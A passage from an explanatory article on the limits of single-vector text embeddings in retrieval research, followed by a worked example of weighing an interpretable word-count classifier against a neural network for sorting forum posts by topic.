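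Bangachev and colleagues also prove that the number of dimensions needed for nearly the largest possible margin grows only in proportion to k × log n, so going from a thousand documents to a million roughly doubles it. Another estimate by Weller and colleagues therefore looks too pessimistic. They adjusted free vectors directly by gradient descent on small problems and extrapolated that 768 dimensions would fail for pairs beyond about 1.7 million documents. Bangachev and colleagues solved such problems in far fewer dimensions with a different training objective, so the estimate partly reflects the training method.

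The newest evidence suggests that the query encoder is a source of retrieval failures. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) kept the document vectors fixed and used the correct answers to calculate a good vector for each query. On nearly all of the paper's 20 datasets, these vectors retrieved more than 95% of the answers. Trained query encoders rarely reached 50%. On LIMIT, a fine-tuned Qwen3 encoder learned its training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the answers for new ones, while GTE-ModernColBERT found 99.8%. The 95% is a generous upper bound, because fitting a vector to known answers is much easier than finding it from the query's words. The paper also tested only one way of fine-tuning.

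Some limits apply to single vectors however they are trained. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) construct search tasks for which single vectors need exponentially many numbers to rank every relevant document above the others, while sets of vectors of moderate size can solve the same tasks. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) is part of the same line of research. Pooling a document into a single vector therefore sometimes reduces accuracy as well as removing the link to the words.

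### Choosing a classifier for the newsgroup posts

Suppose a forum uses the newsgroup classifier to move posts to the right topic, and its rules say that an author must be able to see exactly which words caused a move. On the figures from Arras and colleagues, the network is 0.09 percentage points more accurate. If only one of the two models is right on 10% of the posts, the standard error of this difference is

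√(0.10 / 7,532) ≈ 0.36 percentage points

The true difference could then plausibly lie between 0.6 points in favor of the word-count model and 0.8 points in favor of the network. Even at the network's end of that range, the word-count model would make only eight more mistakes per 1,000 posts. The word-count model is the better choice here because each word's contribution is its weight times its TF-IDF value. The forum should show the constant term separately. It should also not promise how the score would change if a word were deleted, because the model scales each post's vector to length one, so deleting a word changes the values of all the others.

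The forum should include a current dense encoder in the comparison before it decides, since both models date from 2017. If the new encoder got 88% of posts right, for example, the word-count model would make about 80 more mistakes per 1,000 posts, and many authors would receive an exact explanation of a wrong decision. If the forum can accept approximate explanations, it should use the dense model, keep the text and the encoder, and check important word scores by deleting the words and running the model again. It must not use the word-count model's reasons to explain the dense model's decisions, even when both choose the same topic, because they may have relied on different words. If the rule requiring exact reasons can't change, the forum should keep the word-count model and have a person check posts whose top two topics have similar scores.
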